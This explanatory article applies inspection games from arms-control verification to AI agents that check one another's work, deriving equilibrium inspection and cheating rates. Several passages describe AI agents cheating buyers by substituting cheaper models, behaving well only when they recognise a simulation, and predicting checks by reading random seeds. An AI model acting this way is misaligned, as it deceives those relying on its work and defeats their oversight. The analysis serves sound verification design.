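# Inspection Games: From Arms-Control Verification to AI Agents Checking One Another

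## Arms-control inspection and the checking of AI agents

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict over a rule. One party, the inspector, wants the rule kept but has the resources to check only some of the time. The other, the inspectee, is obliged to keep the rule but would gain by breaking it unobserved. Game theorists built the first such models in the early 1960s to study how one state could verify another's compliance with an arms-control treaty, and researchers have since applied them to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. A similar conflict now arises among AI agents, software systems that run on AI models and act for a person or a firm. An agent that buys a computation from another agent, or builds on a teammate's answer, can spend resources checking what it receives or take it on trust.

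Checking takes money, time or computing power, so checking everything may leave an inspector worse off than the violations would have. But an inspector who skips checks predictably makes it easy to cheat. Factory operators who expect inspectors only in odd-numbered months can cheat in the even-numbered ones, and if an AI agent re-runs every tenth job it buys, a seller who notices the pattern can cheat on the other nine. The inspector therefore has to be unpredictable, and still has to work out how often to check and how much violation to expect despite the checks.

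### From test bans to safeguards

The theory began at the RAND Corporation with Dresher (1962), *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use on a longer series of items or events. The items might come off an assembly line under a limit on military production. The events might be seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be an earthquake or a bomb. Statisticians already knew how to sample a batch of goods for defects, but Dresher's violator could tamper with the population to lower the chance of detection, which made the problem a game. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis present it as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows how many inspections remain, sees each one as it happens and chooses a day to make his run.

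Dresher's game was zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. That assumption fits smuggling better than treaties, because a detected treaty violation can leave both governments worse off than compliance would have. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped it. He also noticed that an inspector can announce in advance the probabilities with which he will inspect, while the inspectee can hardly announce the probability with which it will violate an agreement it has promised to keep. Later authors use "inspector leadership" for the advantage an inspector gains by credibly committing to an inspection rate before the inspectee chooses.

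The survey *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty et al., 1996) divides the subject's first decades into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, the work centred on a test ban, relied on game theory and paid less attention to measurement error. The second phase followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Verification under the treaty relies on material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the nuclear material a plant reports with what they can measure. Because measurements are never exact, a small discrepancy may mean theft or noise, so the models had to include statistical decision theory. After about 1985, researchers turned to more intrusive agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to the apparent failures of safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. By the time the handbook chapter *Inspection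 games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) appeared, the field also covered auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The chapter treats inspection as a statistical test in which, unusually, the party being tested can manipulate the data.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory describes a situation by its players, their possible actions, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Four quantities are enough to describe a single encounter between an inspector and an inspectee. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by *c*. If a violation goes uncaught, the inspectee gains *g* and the inspector suffers harm *L*. If it is caught, the inspectee loses *f*. Both *g* and *f* are measured relative to the inspectee's payoff from complying. If an inspection catches every violation and prevents the harm, the payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's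 first in each cell.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −*c*, 0 | −*c*, −*f* |
| Inspector does not check | 0, 0 | −*L*, *g* |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Suppose that *L* is larger than *c*, so that checking is worthwhile when there is a violation to find. If the inspectee complies, the inspector's best response is not to check, which saves *c*. If the inspector does not check, the inspectee's best response is to violate. But if the inspectee violates, the inspector should check, and if the inspector checks, the inspectee should comply, which restarts the cycle. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives this cycle as the intuitive reason why the players must randomise.

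A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No single cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player would gain by switching. There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose among their actions at random with fixed probabilities. The inspector checks with probability *p*, the inspection rate, and the inspectee violates with probability *q*, the violation rate. In equilibrium, *p* is set so that the inspectee expects the same payoff from violating as from complying, and *q* is set so that the inspector expects the same payoff from checking as from not checking. The four payoffs determine both rates. Since *q* is above zero, violations still occur sometimes even when both players are perfectly rational.

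### What it means to inspect an AI agent

A nuclear inspector can visit a plant and examine its accounts, while someone checking an AI agent has other things to examine, some of which take far more resources to inspect than others.

The most direct thing to inspect in an AI agent is its source code, or for a neural network its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If the program is short, a reader can sometimes prove what it will do. If it contains a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also notes that in most practical settings agents see only part of one another. For example, a deployed model answers queries without exposing its weights,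 or two agents know little more than that they come from the same company.

Simulation requires less understanding. Here it means running or analysing another agent's program to learn what it will do before dealing with it. An inspector can run a copy of a program that nobody can interpret, but this takes computing time and a test environment that the copy cannot distinguish from the real thing. In the running example of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), a saver called Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test an AI financial assistant before she trusts it with $100,000.

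An inspector can also check an agent by repeating the agent's work. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) consider a network in which independent servers sell the use of large language models. A dishonest server could run a model with 13 billion parameters, charge for one with 70 billion and keep the difference. With a set probability, their protocol picks a second server to repeat the job and compares the two outputs. Each check requires one full run of the model. Honest servers must always produce the same output, so the protocol fixes the random seed and replaces ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can differ between machines.

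Checking a computation can take much less work than performing it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on untrusted computers. Each provider attached a compact commitment to its computations, which a verifier could audit up to 100 times faster than the provider had produced the output. Auditing only a random sample could reduce the work further. *HadAgent* (2026), a blockchain design for AI services, also re-evaluates a random subset of recent tasks, so servers cannot predict which tasks will be checked. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), language-model agents work as a team, and each can pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle, which it must then solve itself.

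Logs, the records of what an agent did, are the closest item in this list to material accountancy, and they share its weakness. If the inspectee keeps the records, the inspector must ask whether they are true. Reading them also takes effort. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, argue that verifying what a partner did is likely to take more effort when the partner is an intelligent agent, because such agents are less transparent than people and their designers may have made them hide relevant information. They use this argument as a premise for a model of repeated dealings and did not measure the effort. The hundredfold saving in *INTELLECT-2* shows that the opposite can be true for some kinds of work.

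### Programs that read one another

A separate line of theory studies agents that inspect one another completely. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a computer program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004. It is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others' programs stay the same.

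The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game is mutual defection, even though both prefer mutual cooperation. Programs that can read each other's code can avoid this outcome. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and a player who substitutes any other program faces defection. This cooperation is fragile because a stray space in one program's code would break it. A later program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is large enough, although each one's cooperation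 appears to depend on the other's.

Almost all of this work assumes that the time a program spends reading doesn't affect its payoff. Kovařík and colleagues name one exception, a 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow in which payoffs shrink as programs take longer to compute. In Duclaux and colleagues' definitions, payoffs depend only on the actions played, so a program can search through long proofs without reducing its payoff.

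If searching for a proof lowers a program's payoff, DupocBot is no longer a best response to itself. A program that cooperates without searching would get the same cooperation from DupocBot and a higher payoff. But the best response to that program is to defect, so the best responses cycle as they do in the inspection game. Two CliqueBots can still sustain cooperation if reading each other's code lowers their payoffs only slightly. Each defects against any program unlike itself, so a program that stopped reading would be detected and lose the other's cooperation. This argument is derived from the published definitions and is not itself a published theorem.

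### Inspection after the act and before it

A treaty inspector looks for something that has already happened or is under way. In von Stengel's model, the inspector discovers a violation only by inspecting in the period when it occurs. Discovery ends the game with a penalty, which is the only deterrent. If the inspectee steals nuclear material in an uninspected period, he keeps it even if an inspector catches him at a later theft.

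Reading or simulating an agent can reveal a violation before the agent commits it. Alice runs a copy of the assistant in a sandbox, and if the copy steals the money, she does not hire the assistant. The only loss is the resources spent on the test. Her sanction is refusing to hire, so she needs no court, treaty organisation or deposit to enforce it.

Refusal is often a mild sanction, however. In the same example, the assistant's maker earns $25,000 from honest service, $150,000 from a successful theft and nothing if it is refused. Compared with complying, it gains $125,000 from an uncaught violation and loses only $25,000 if caught. An inspector who can only refuse the deal can take away only what the deal was worth to the inspectee, and has to check often to make up for the small penalty. The network that Zhang and Wang describe can demand a deposit from each server and confiscate it, so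 its designers can choose how much a violator loses.

Checking in advance also depends on the plan staying the same, which is not a concern for an inspector who examines finished work. Kovařík and colleagues note that advance checks can fail if the other party hands over fake source code or changes the program after sharing it, or if the agent recognises the simulation and behaves well only there.

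Some checks on agents fall between the two cases. In Chen's experiment, an agent spends resources to check a wrong answer after a teammate has endorsed it but before the team has acted on it. The check prevents the harm without punishing anybody. This may be the usual situation for work that agents hand to one another, and it means that a late check can be worth doing even when there is no penalty. The inspector's saving from a check and the inspectee's loss from being caught are separate quantities, so the table above lists *L* and *f* separately.

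### How far the two literatures have met

Little work applies inspection games directly to AI agents. The closest is *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which applies Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime to one language model that solves problems and another that decides whether to audit the answers. In Becker's theory, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Under the paper's assumptions about rewards, the game has no equilibrium without randomisation, for the same circular reason as in arms control. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the inspection game itself for 150 rounds, as an employee facing an algorithmic employer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyses a client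 who commits in advance to inspecting delegated AI work at random, for instance one in ten of the code modules that have passed a first evaluation.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the 2002 handbook chapter, but treats an organisation that holds data as the inspectee and the organisation's auditor as the inspector.

Other researchers have reached the same structure from different starting points. Kovařík and colleagues build on the theory of commitment and on program equilibrium, and cite neither Dresher nor Maschler. Chen draws on experiments with trust games. Zhang and Wang start from blockchain design. They report earlier work which found that in most existing decentralised systems a validator's best strategy is to cheat a certain percentage of the time, a result that an arms-control theorist of the 1960s would have recognised.

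Most of what inspection theory implies for AI agents therefore has to be derived from its theorems. These hold for any players with the stated payoffs and information, whether governments or programs. Whether actual agents behave like such players is an empirical question. The word "incentive" also needs care. Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an incentive toward a behaviour only when its training signal makes that behaviour more probable, which requires no conscious weighing of rewards. Under that definition, a penalty changes a trained model's behaviour through further training, and a model whose weights stay fixed can respond to the inspection rate only through what it is told or observes during the encounter.

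## The single-round game and its equilibrium inspection rate

Suppose one AI agent buys a single computation from another and can re-check the result before using it. The buyer is the inspector and the seller is the inspectee. The seller charges 10 cents for a job that costs 8 cents to compute properly, so it makes a profit of 2 cents. If it runs a smaller model for 4 cents instead, it makes 6 cents. But if a re-check exposes the substitution, the seller gets no payment and forfeits a 10-cent deposit to the marketplace, so it loses 14 cents.

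An uncaught violation earns the seller 4 cents more than honest work, and a caught one leaves it 16 cents worse off than honest work. A re-check costs the buyer 5 cents, and acting on a bad result costs it 50 cents, so *g* = 4, *f* = 16, *c* = 5 and *L* = 50. These amounts are illustrative and do not come from a real marketplace. Each cell of the table lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Seller complies | Seller violates |
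|---|---|---|
| Buyer checks | −*c*, 0 = −5, 0 | −*c*, −*f* = −5, −16 |
| Buyer does not check | 0, 0 | −*L*, *g* = −50, 4 |

Each agent chooses without seeing the other's choice. A check always exposes a violation and prevents the whole loss, and it never flags an honest seller. Less reliable checks change both rates.

### Why no fixed choice is stable

At these prices, the best responses again form a cycle. If the buyer does not check, the seller gains 4 cents by violating, but if the seller violates, the buyer cuts its loss from 50 cents to 5 by checking. If the buyer checks, the seller avoids a loss of 16 cents by complying, and if the seller complies, the buyer saves 5 cents by not checking.

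Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe the same cycle between a software vendor and a customer who may break the terms of a licence. They note that if each side prepares for the worst, the vendor always inspects and the customer always complies, but the vendor could then save money by not inspecting. The buyer has the same problem. If it checks every job, it never loses more than 5 cents, but once the seller responds by complying, the checks are wasted.

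### Deriving the two rates

Suppose the buyer checks with probability *p*. A seller that complies gets 0 either way. A seller that violates gains *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *f* with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* = *g* − *p*(*g* + *f*).

The seller is indifferent between violating and complying when this equals 0, which gives

*p*\* = *g*/(*g* + *f*) = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2.

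At an inspection rate of 0.1, violating would earn the seller 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents on average, so it would always violate. At 0.3, violating would lose the seller 2 cents on average, so it would always comply. The equilibrium rate *p*\* is therefore also the deterrence threshold, the lowest inspection rate at which violating no longer pays.

Now suppose the seller violates with probability *q*. Checking costs the buyer *c* whatever the seller has done. Not checking costs it *L* with probability *q*. The buyer is indifferent when

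−*c* = −*qL*, so *q*\* = *c*/*L* = 5/50 = 0.1.

If the seller violated in 5% of jobs, skipping the check would cost the buyer an average of 2.5 cents per job, less than the 5 cents a check costs, so the buyer would never check. At 20%, skipping would cost an average of 10 cents, so the buyer would always check.

These two rates form the only equilibrium if *c* is below *L*. At any other inspection rate, the seller has a single best action and takes it every time. The buyer then has a single best action too, but no pair of fixed actions is stable.

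Over 1,000 such purchases, the buyer would check about 200 results and the seller would cheat on about 100. Since the two choices are independent, the buyer would check about 20 of the violations and miss the other 80. The seller gains 80 × 4 = 320 cents from the missed violations and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents on the checked ones, so it earns the same as it would by being honest. The buyer spends 1,000 cents on checks and loses 4,000 cents to missed violations, for an expected payoff of −5 cents per purchase.

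The buyer would pay the same if it checked every job. Random checking saves it four checks out of five, but the undetected violations cost it as much as it saves. The buyer can do better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance.

Published versions of the game often count the penalty differently. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), a punished offender keeps the gain from the crime, so the inspection rate is the gain divided by the punishment. In the purchase above, the punishment would be 20 cents, which leaves a net loss of 16 cents after the gain of 4, so the rate is still 4/20.

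More generally, *q*\*, the equilibrium rate of cheating, is the cost of an inspection divided by the harm it prevents. In Turocy and von Stengel's example, an inspection costs the vendor 1. An uncaught violation leaves the vendor at −10 and a caught one at −6, including the cost of the inspection. The inspection therefore prevents 5 of the 10 units of harm, and *q*\* is 1/5, or 0.2. A buyer who discovers a bad result too late to undo all the damage should use the recoverable part of the harm in place of *L*.

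### Why each rate depends on the other side's payoffs

The inspection rate depends only on the seller's payoffs, *g* and *f*, and the violation rate depends only on the buyer's, *c* and *L*. Turocy and von Stengel call this the least intuitive aspect of a mixed equilibrium. A larger penalty *f* lowers the inspection rate but does not change how often the seller cheats, even though one would expect it to reduce cheating.

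This is because a player randomises only when both its actions pay the same, which depends on what the other player does. A check is worth 5 cents to the buyer only if it is likely enough to find a violation, and only the seller controls that likelihood. If violations became more common than one in ten, the buyer would check everything and cheating would become unprofitable. If they became rarer, the buyer would stop checking and cheating would always be profitable. The equilibrium violation rate therefore depends only on the buyer's costs, and the equilibrium inspection rate depends only on the seller's gain and loss.

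Von Stengel proves that in his game with many periods, each player's equilibrium strategy holds the opponent to the lowest payoff the opponent can be forced to accept. In the single purchase, the buyer's checks hold the seller to 0, and the seller's violations hold the buyer to −5.

An indifferent player has no positive reason to choose one probability over another, which looks like a weakness in the argument, since a seller that does equally well by complying seems to have no reason to gamble. Turocy and von Stengel reply that if the seller always complied, checking would be pointless, and once the buyer stopped checking, complying would no longer be optimal. This shows that no other pair of strategies is consistent, but it doesn't explain why an actual seller would cheat in exactly one job out of ten. Several of the interpretations of mixing below are attempts to explain that.

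The buyer needs only the ratio of the seller's loss to its gain to set *p*\*. Here the loss is four times the gain, so one check in five is enough. The payoffs need not be money. Turocy and von Stengel note that getting caught may bring embarrassment as well as a fine, and that a payoff can include a player's attitude to risk. If a violator becomes indifferent when the odds of getting caught are 1 to 20, then getting caught is by definition 20 times as bad as success is good.

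This analysis does not apply to a seller that makes only honest mistakes. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates inspection games from quality control because production faults are not the work of a strategic adversary. Suppose 3% of a seller's results are wrong by accident, whatever the buyer does. Skipping a check then costs the buyer 1.5 cents on average, less than the cost of a check, so it should never check. If 15% are wrong, it should always check. The threshold is again *c*/*L*, or 10%, but the buyer does not need to randomise on either side of it. A seller whose honest error rate is above 10% therefore has little chance to cheat, because its buyer already has reason to check every result.

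### Boundary cases

When *c* is greater than *L*, the circle breaks because the buyer never checks. Suppose a bad result would lose the buyer only 3 cents, but checking still costs 5. The buyer is then better off not checking even if it knows that the seller has cheated. The seller therefore always violates, and the payoffs are −3 for the buyer and 4 for the seller. The penalty has no effect because no check ever triggers it. For AI agents, this suggests that a buyer should expect cheating on small, low-value tasks if checking them one by one is its only protection.

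The inspection rate approaches 1 as *f* approaches 0. Without a deposit, the seller in the example would lose only its 2 cents of profit and the 4 cents it spent on computing, so *f* would be 6 and the buyer would have to check 40% of jobs. *f* falls to 0 if honest work earns no profit and the seller can cheat by returning a made-up answer that takes no computing. The buyer then has to check every job to remove the gain from cheating, and even then the seller has no reason to prefer compliance. Any violation rate of 10% or more is consistent with equilibrium in this case.

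If inspection is free (*c* = 0), the equilibrium violation rate is 0, and the buyer can check at any rate from 0.2 to 1 without lowering its payoff. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) leaves inspection costs out of a model of arms-control verification. In that model, legal behaviour is the inspected state's only equilibrium strategy if inspections are likely enough to detect a violation and cause no false alarms.

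Checks on AI agents are rarely free, but some are very cheap. If a technique like the one in INTELLECT-2 cut the cost of a re-check a hundredfold, from 5 cents to 0.05 cents, the equilibrium violation rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, while the inspection rate would stay at 20%. Cheaper checks reduce cheating in this model because checking becomes worthwhile for the buyer at a lower violation rate.

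### What a mixed strategy means for software

The most literal way to play a mixed strategy is with a random number generator. A conventional program can draw a number between 0 and 1 before each purchase and check the result if the number is below 0.2.

Language models are much worse at this when unaided. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they chose the less likely letter in only 52 of 14,400 replies, whereas following the instruction would have produced about 2,500. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports the same kind of failure when a model has to output a 1 or a 0 with a given probability. If a buyer agent behaves this way, it may never check a job, even when its prompt includes an instruction to check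 one in five.

Showing the models their past choices created a different problem. When Google's Gemma 4 was asked to choose a letter with probability one third, it chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-decision sequences. Independent draws would have produced exactly three in about 12 of them. Because the model was filling a quota, a seller that had already seen three checks could safely cheat for the rest of the sequence.

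An external random number tool largely solved this. Across the six models, the average gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes this as a problem of execution, because models can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it.

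But a model also has to choose the right probability. Foster had the models play a game with the same circular best responses as the inspection game. Raising one player's prize for an action should have left that player's equilibrium choice at 50–50, but at the highest prize the models chose the better-paid action 95% to 99.7% of the time, much as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. In many of the replies Foster read, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly and then picked one action anyway. Access to the random number tool helped only the models that used it, and at the higher prizes Gemma 4 used it in 7% of decisions. Foster advises prescribing the probability where it is known and also supplying the randomising device. For the buyer, that means calculating *p*\* and making the draw in ordinary code, then having the model carry out the check.

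A mixed strategy can also describe a population. Instead of one seller cheating in 10% of jobs, 10% of sellers may always cheat while the rest never do. A buyer matched with a random seller faces the same odds. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats the two descriptions as equivalent. In the population version, no individual seller has to randomise, and the shares could arise because more profitable programs spread.

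For software, however, the equivalence can fail. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows why with rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks its move with a random number generator that the simulation cannot predict, simulating the robot reveals only that each move has a probability of one third. If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots, one for each move, simulating the chosen robot reveals its move. Similarly, a buyer who simulates a seller's program would expose one that always cheats. If the program cheats at random in 10% of jobs, the buyer would learn only that rate, unless the buyer could also predict its random numbers.

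In the third reading, the randomness lies in what each side doesn't know about the other. In his purification theorem of 1973, John Harsanyi proved that a mixed equilibrium can arise among players who never randomise, provided each has some private information about its own payoffs. Suppose the buyer's checking cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4.9 and 5.1 cents and the seller's gain anywhere between 3.9 and 4.1, and each agent knows only its own figure. In equilibrium, the buyer checks if its cost is below about 4.94 cents, and the seller cheats if its gain is above about 4.08. Each agent's own figure determines its choice, but the other agent can't see that figure. The seller therefore expects the buyer to check with probability 0.203, and the buyer expects the seller to cheat with probability 0.099. As the two ranges narrow, these probabilities approach 0.2 and 0.1.

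This reading suits AI agents whose computing costs change from hour to hour. It also answers the question of why an indifferent player would mix, since hardly any player is exactly indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, similarly allow a mixed equilibrium to describe players' uncertain beliefs about their opponents. The buyer's computing costs must stay private, however, because a seller that could see them would know exactly which jobs were safe to cheat on.

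### Why the check must be unpredictable

Rasmusen (2009), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, points out that a strategy only has to look random to the other players, so a player could base it on the time of day or the temperature. The inspection rate alone does not deter a seller that can tell which jobs the buyer will check. Suppose the buyer re-checked exactly every fifth job and the seller cheated on all the others. Over 1,000 purchases, the buyer would still spend 1,000 cents on checks, but it would lose 40,000 cents to violations, compared with 4,000 in equilibrium. Checks and violations together would cost it an average of 41 cents per purchase.

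Avenhaus found signs of this on Munich's public transport. In his model of ticket inspection, the equilibrium inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the city's figures roughly fitted. The model also predicts that income from fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Another was that the inspectors took too little account of when and how often different passengers travelled.

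An AI seller could also predict checks by obtaining the seed of the buyer's random number generator, which would let it reproduce every draw, or by running the same model as the buyer and learning which choices that model tends to make. Foster estimated that an opponent who had observed the models' past choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, even when they had access to a random number tool. The buyer can avoid both problems by making each draw from a source the seller cannot read, after the seller has delivered the result. Then, even if the seller knows that the rate is 0.2 and has read the buyer's code, it cannot tell whether the buyer will check a given job.

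## What larger penalties and inspection rewards change

In the single-round game, a marketplace does not reduce cheating by raising the deposit that a seller forfeits when a buyer catches it cheating. The economic theory of crime that prevailed before game theorists took up the question predicts that a larger deposit does reduce cheating.

### Penalties when the chance of detection is fixed

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offence as a gamble. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources for something else. Raising either the probability of conviction or the size of the punishment makes the gamble worse, so fewer people take it.

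The running example has the same result if the buyer checks 15% of jobs whatever the seller does. With a 10-cent deposit, a caught seller loses *f* = 16 cents relative to honest work, and cheating earns it 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so it cheats. If the marketplace raises the deposit to 30 cents, *f* becomes 36 and cheating loses the seller 2 cents on average, so it complies.

Becker also compared the costs of the two deterrents. Catching more offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, they respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, so a government can halve the probability, double the punishment and have the same number of offences at lower cost. By this reasoning, the best policy is a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment. Becker did not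 go that far, partly because early estimates for seven American felonies suggested that the chance of conviction deterred offenders more than the punishment did. In his model, that means offenders like risk, and the best policy is then a moderate chance of conviction and a moderate punishment.

### When the inspector responds

Tsebelis (1989) argued in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that the chance of getting caught depends on how police respond to potential offenders. Someone without an umbrella can take the probability of rain as given, because it does not depend on who stays at home. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who have less reason to patrol if nobody speeds. Tsebelis called treating such an opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". He argued that if the game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, a change in one player's payoffs alters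 the other player's equilibrium strategy. A larger penalty therefore reduces the frequency of enforcement and leaves the frequency of crime unchanged.

In the running example, the larger deposit lowers the equilibrium inspection rate *p*\* from 0.2 (4/20) to 0.1 (4/40). The violation rate *q*\* stays at 0.1.

| Per 1,000 purchases | Deposit 10 cents (*f* = 16) | Deposit 30 cents (*f* = 36) |
|---|---|---|
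| Checks | 200 | 100 |
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Violations caught | 20 | 10 |
| Violations missed | 80 | 90 |
| Buyer's average payoff | −5 cents | −5 cents |
| Deposits forfeited | 200 cents | 300 cents |

The larger deposit increases the number of bad results that reach the buyer's work. The buyer saves 500 cents on checks but loses the same amount to the ten extra violations it misses. The seller breaks even in both columns, so the only gain is the marketplace's 100 cents.

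Here the buyer and seller arrive at Becker's cheap policy without a government choosing it. Becker treats an offender as keeping the gain and then paying the punishment, so in his terms the punishment doubles from 20 cents to 40. The buyer responds by halving its inspection rate, which is exactly enough to make a risk-neutral seller no worse off cheating than being honest.

In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) describe the intuition as a sequence in which offenders respond to a heavier penalty by offending less, the police notice and enforce less, and offenders then resume. A heavier penalty could therefore deter for a while even if Tsebelis is right about the eventual outcome.

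### Repeated dealings and more than two players

The first objections came the following year in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), an exchange between Tsebelis and two critics. William Bianco argued that the model should be a repeated game because the players meet repeatedly. The two sides can then agree that one will not offend as long as the other does not inspect, according to the summary of his point in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). Such a deal avoids both inspections and punishments, and a heavier punishment makes it easier to sustain. Tsebelis answered that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police and few inhabitants.

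His answer implies that a buyer on an open marketplace, where any seller can register under a new name, is like someone in a large city, while two firms' agents that trade every day are closer to the small town. Even there, the buyer would have to share its savings to give the seller a reason to keep its side of the deal, because in the running example peace would save the buyer 5 cents per purchase and the seller nothing.

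In the same exchange, Peter Ordeshook objected that a two-player model cannot represent law enforcement. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out when the number of players matters. They accept Tsebelis's criticism of Becker's approach but find that Tsebelis's result holds only in some games, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position.

A shared inspector is one such link. Suppose a buyer uses two sellers and has time to re-check only one result per round. Each seller gains 4 cents by cheating and loses only 2 if caught, so deterring either one takes an inspection rate of two-thirds. The buyer cannot reach that rate for both, and in equilibrium both always cheat. If the first seller's loss rises to 16, a rate of 0.2 is enough to deter that seller. This leaves enough checks to deter the other, and both sellers' violation rates fall to *c*/*L*,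 or 10%, even though only one seller's penalty increased. This case extends the running example and does not come from Weissing and Ostrom, but it shows that Tsebelis's result assumes the inspector can inspect as often as deterrence requires.

### Choices between honest work and the worst violation

In the basic game a seller either complies or commits one particular violation. Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected in 1992 that real offenders choose how far to go and police choose how hard to look. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, recounts their comparison with a shopper who finds apples too expensive. If the price drops, the shopper may buy two or three, but may still buy none if the shop sells apples only in lots of fifty. All-or-nothing choices can hide a response to incentives in the same way. Tsebelis replied with a model in which even large changes in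 penalties had no effect on offenders' strategies, and he attributed his critics' result to the non-linear payoffs they had assumed.

Franckx reconciles the two positions in a model where the inspectee chooses among several levels of compliance and the agency cannot commit to an inspection rate. The schedule of fines determines which two levels the inspectee randomizes between. The probability of each then depends only on the agency's costs and benefits from inspecting. A small change in the fines therefore changes only the inspection rate, but a large enough one can move the inspectee to a different violation.

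The seller could, for example, substitute a mid-sized model that saves it 2 cents and does the buyer 20 cents of harm. If a caught seller loses its payment and a 10-cent deposit whichever model it substitutes, a 10% inspection rate deters the mid-sized model and a 20% rate deters the small one. The buyer then checks 20% of jobs, and the seller's only violation is using the small model in one job out of ten. Raising the loss for the small model from 16 cents to 30 lowers the inspection rate to about 12% and changes nothing else. Raising it to 56 makes the small model unattractive at any inspection rate above 7%. The buyer then checks 10% of jobs and the seller uses the mid-sized model in a quarter of them (5/20), so the heavy penalty has replaced the worst violation with a milder, more frequent one.

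### Who receives the penalty

Franckx assumes that the agency does not keep the fines, and Tsebelis's result depends on the same assumption. Chiarini and Marzano call the assumption unrealistic for tax evasion, where the authority that audits a taxpayer also collects the fine. In their tax game, the equilibrium evasion rate equals the cost of an audit divided by the sum of the tax and the fine. A larger fine lowers both the evasion rate and the audit rate. Evasion falls because each successful audit brings in more money, so the authority is willing to audit even when fewer taxpayers evade.

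The marketplace can copy this arrangement by paying the forfeited deposit to the buyer that caught the seller. The violation rate becomes *c*/(*L* + deposit), which is 5/60, or 8.3%, with a 10-cent deposit and 5/80, or 6.25%, with a 30-cent deposit. The larger deposit still lowers the inspection rate from 20% to 10%, but now it also reduces cheating. The buyer also gains a motive to report violations that never happened, so the arrangement needs evidence that a third party can examine.

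### Whether anyone has to randomise

Chiarini and Marzano also dispute Tsebelis's interpretation of his equilibrium. They argue that each tax evader has private information, for instance about the chance of getting a fine reduced on appeal, that makes one action strictly better, so evaders do not choose at random. Using Harsanyi's purification theorem, they conclude that tougher sentences do deter, provided that punishment is certain.

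Purification alone does not support that conclusion. In the earlier example where each agent's private figure varies by only 0.1 cent either way, nobody randomises, yet raising *f* from 16 to 36 lowers the violation rate only from 9.88% to 9.84%. In the tax game, the deterrent effect arises because the authority keeps the fine.

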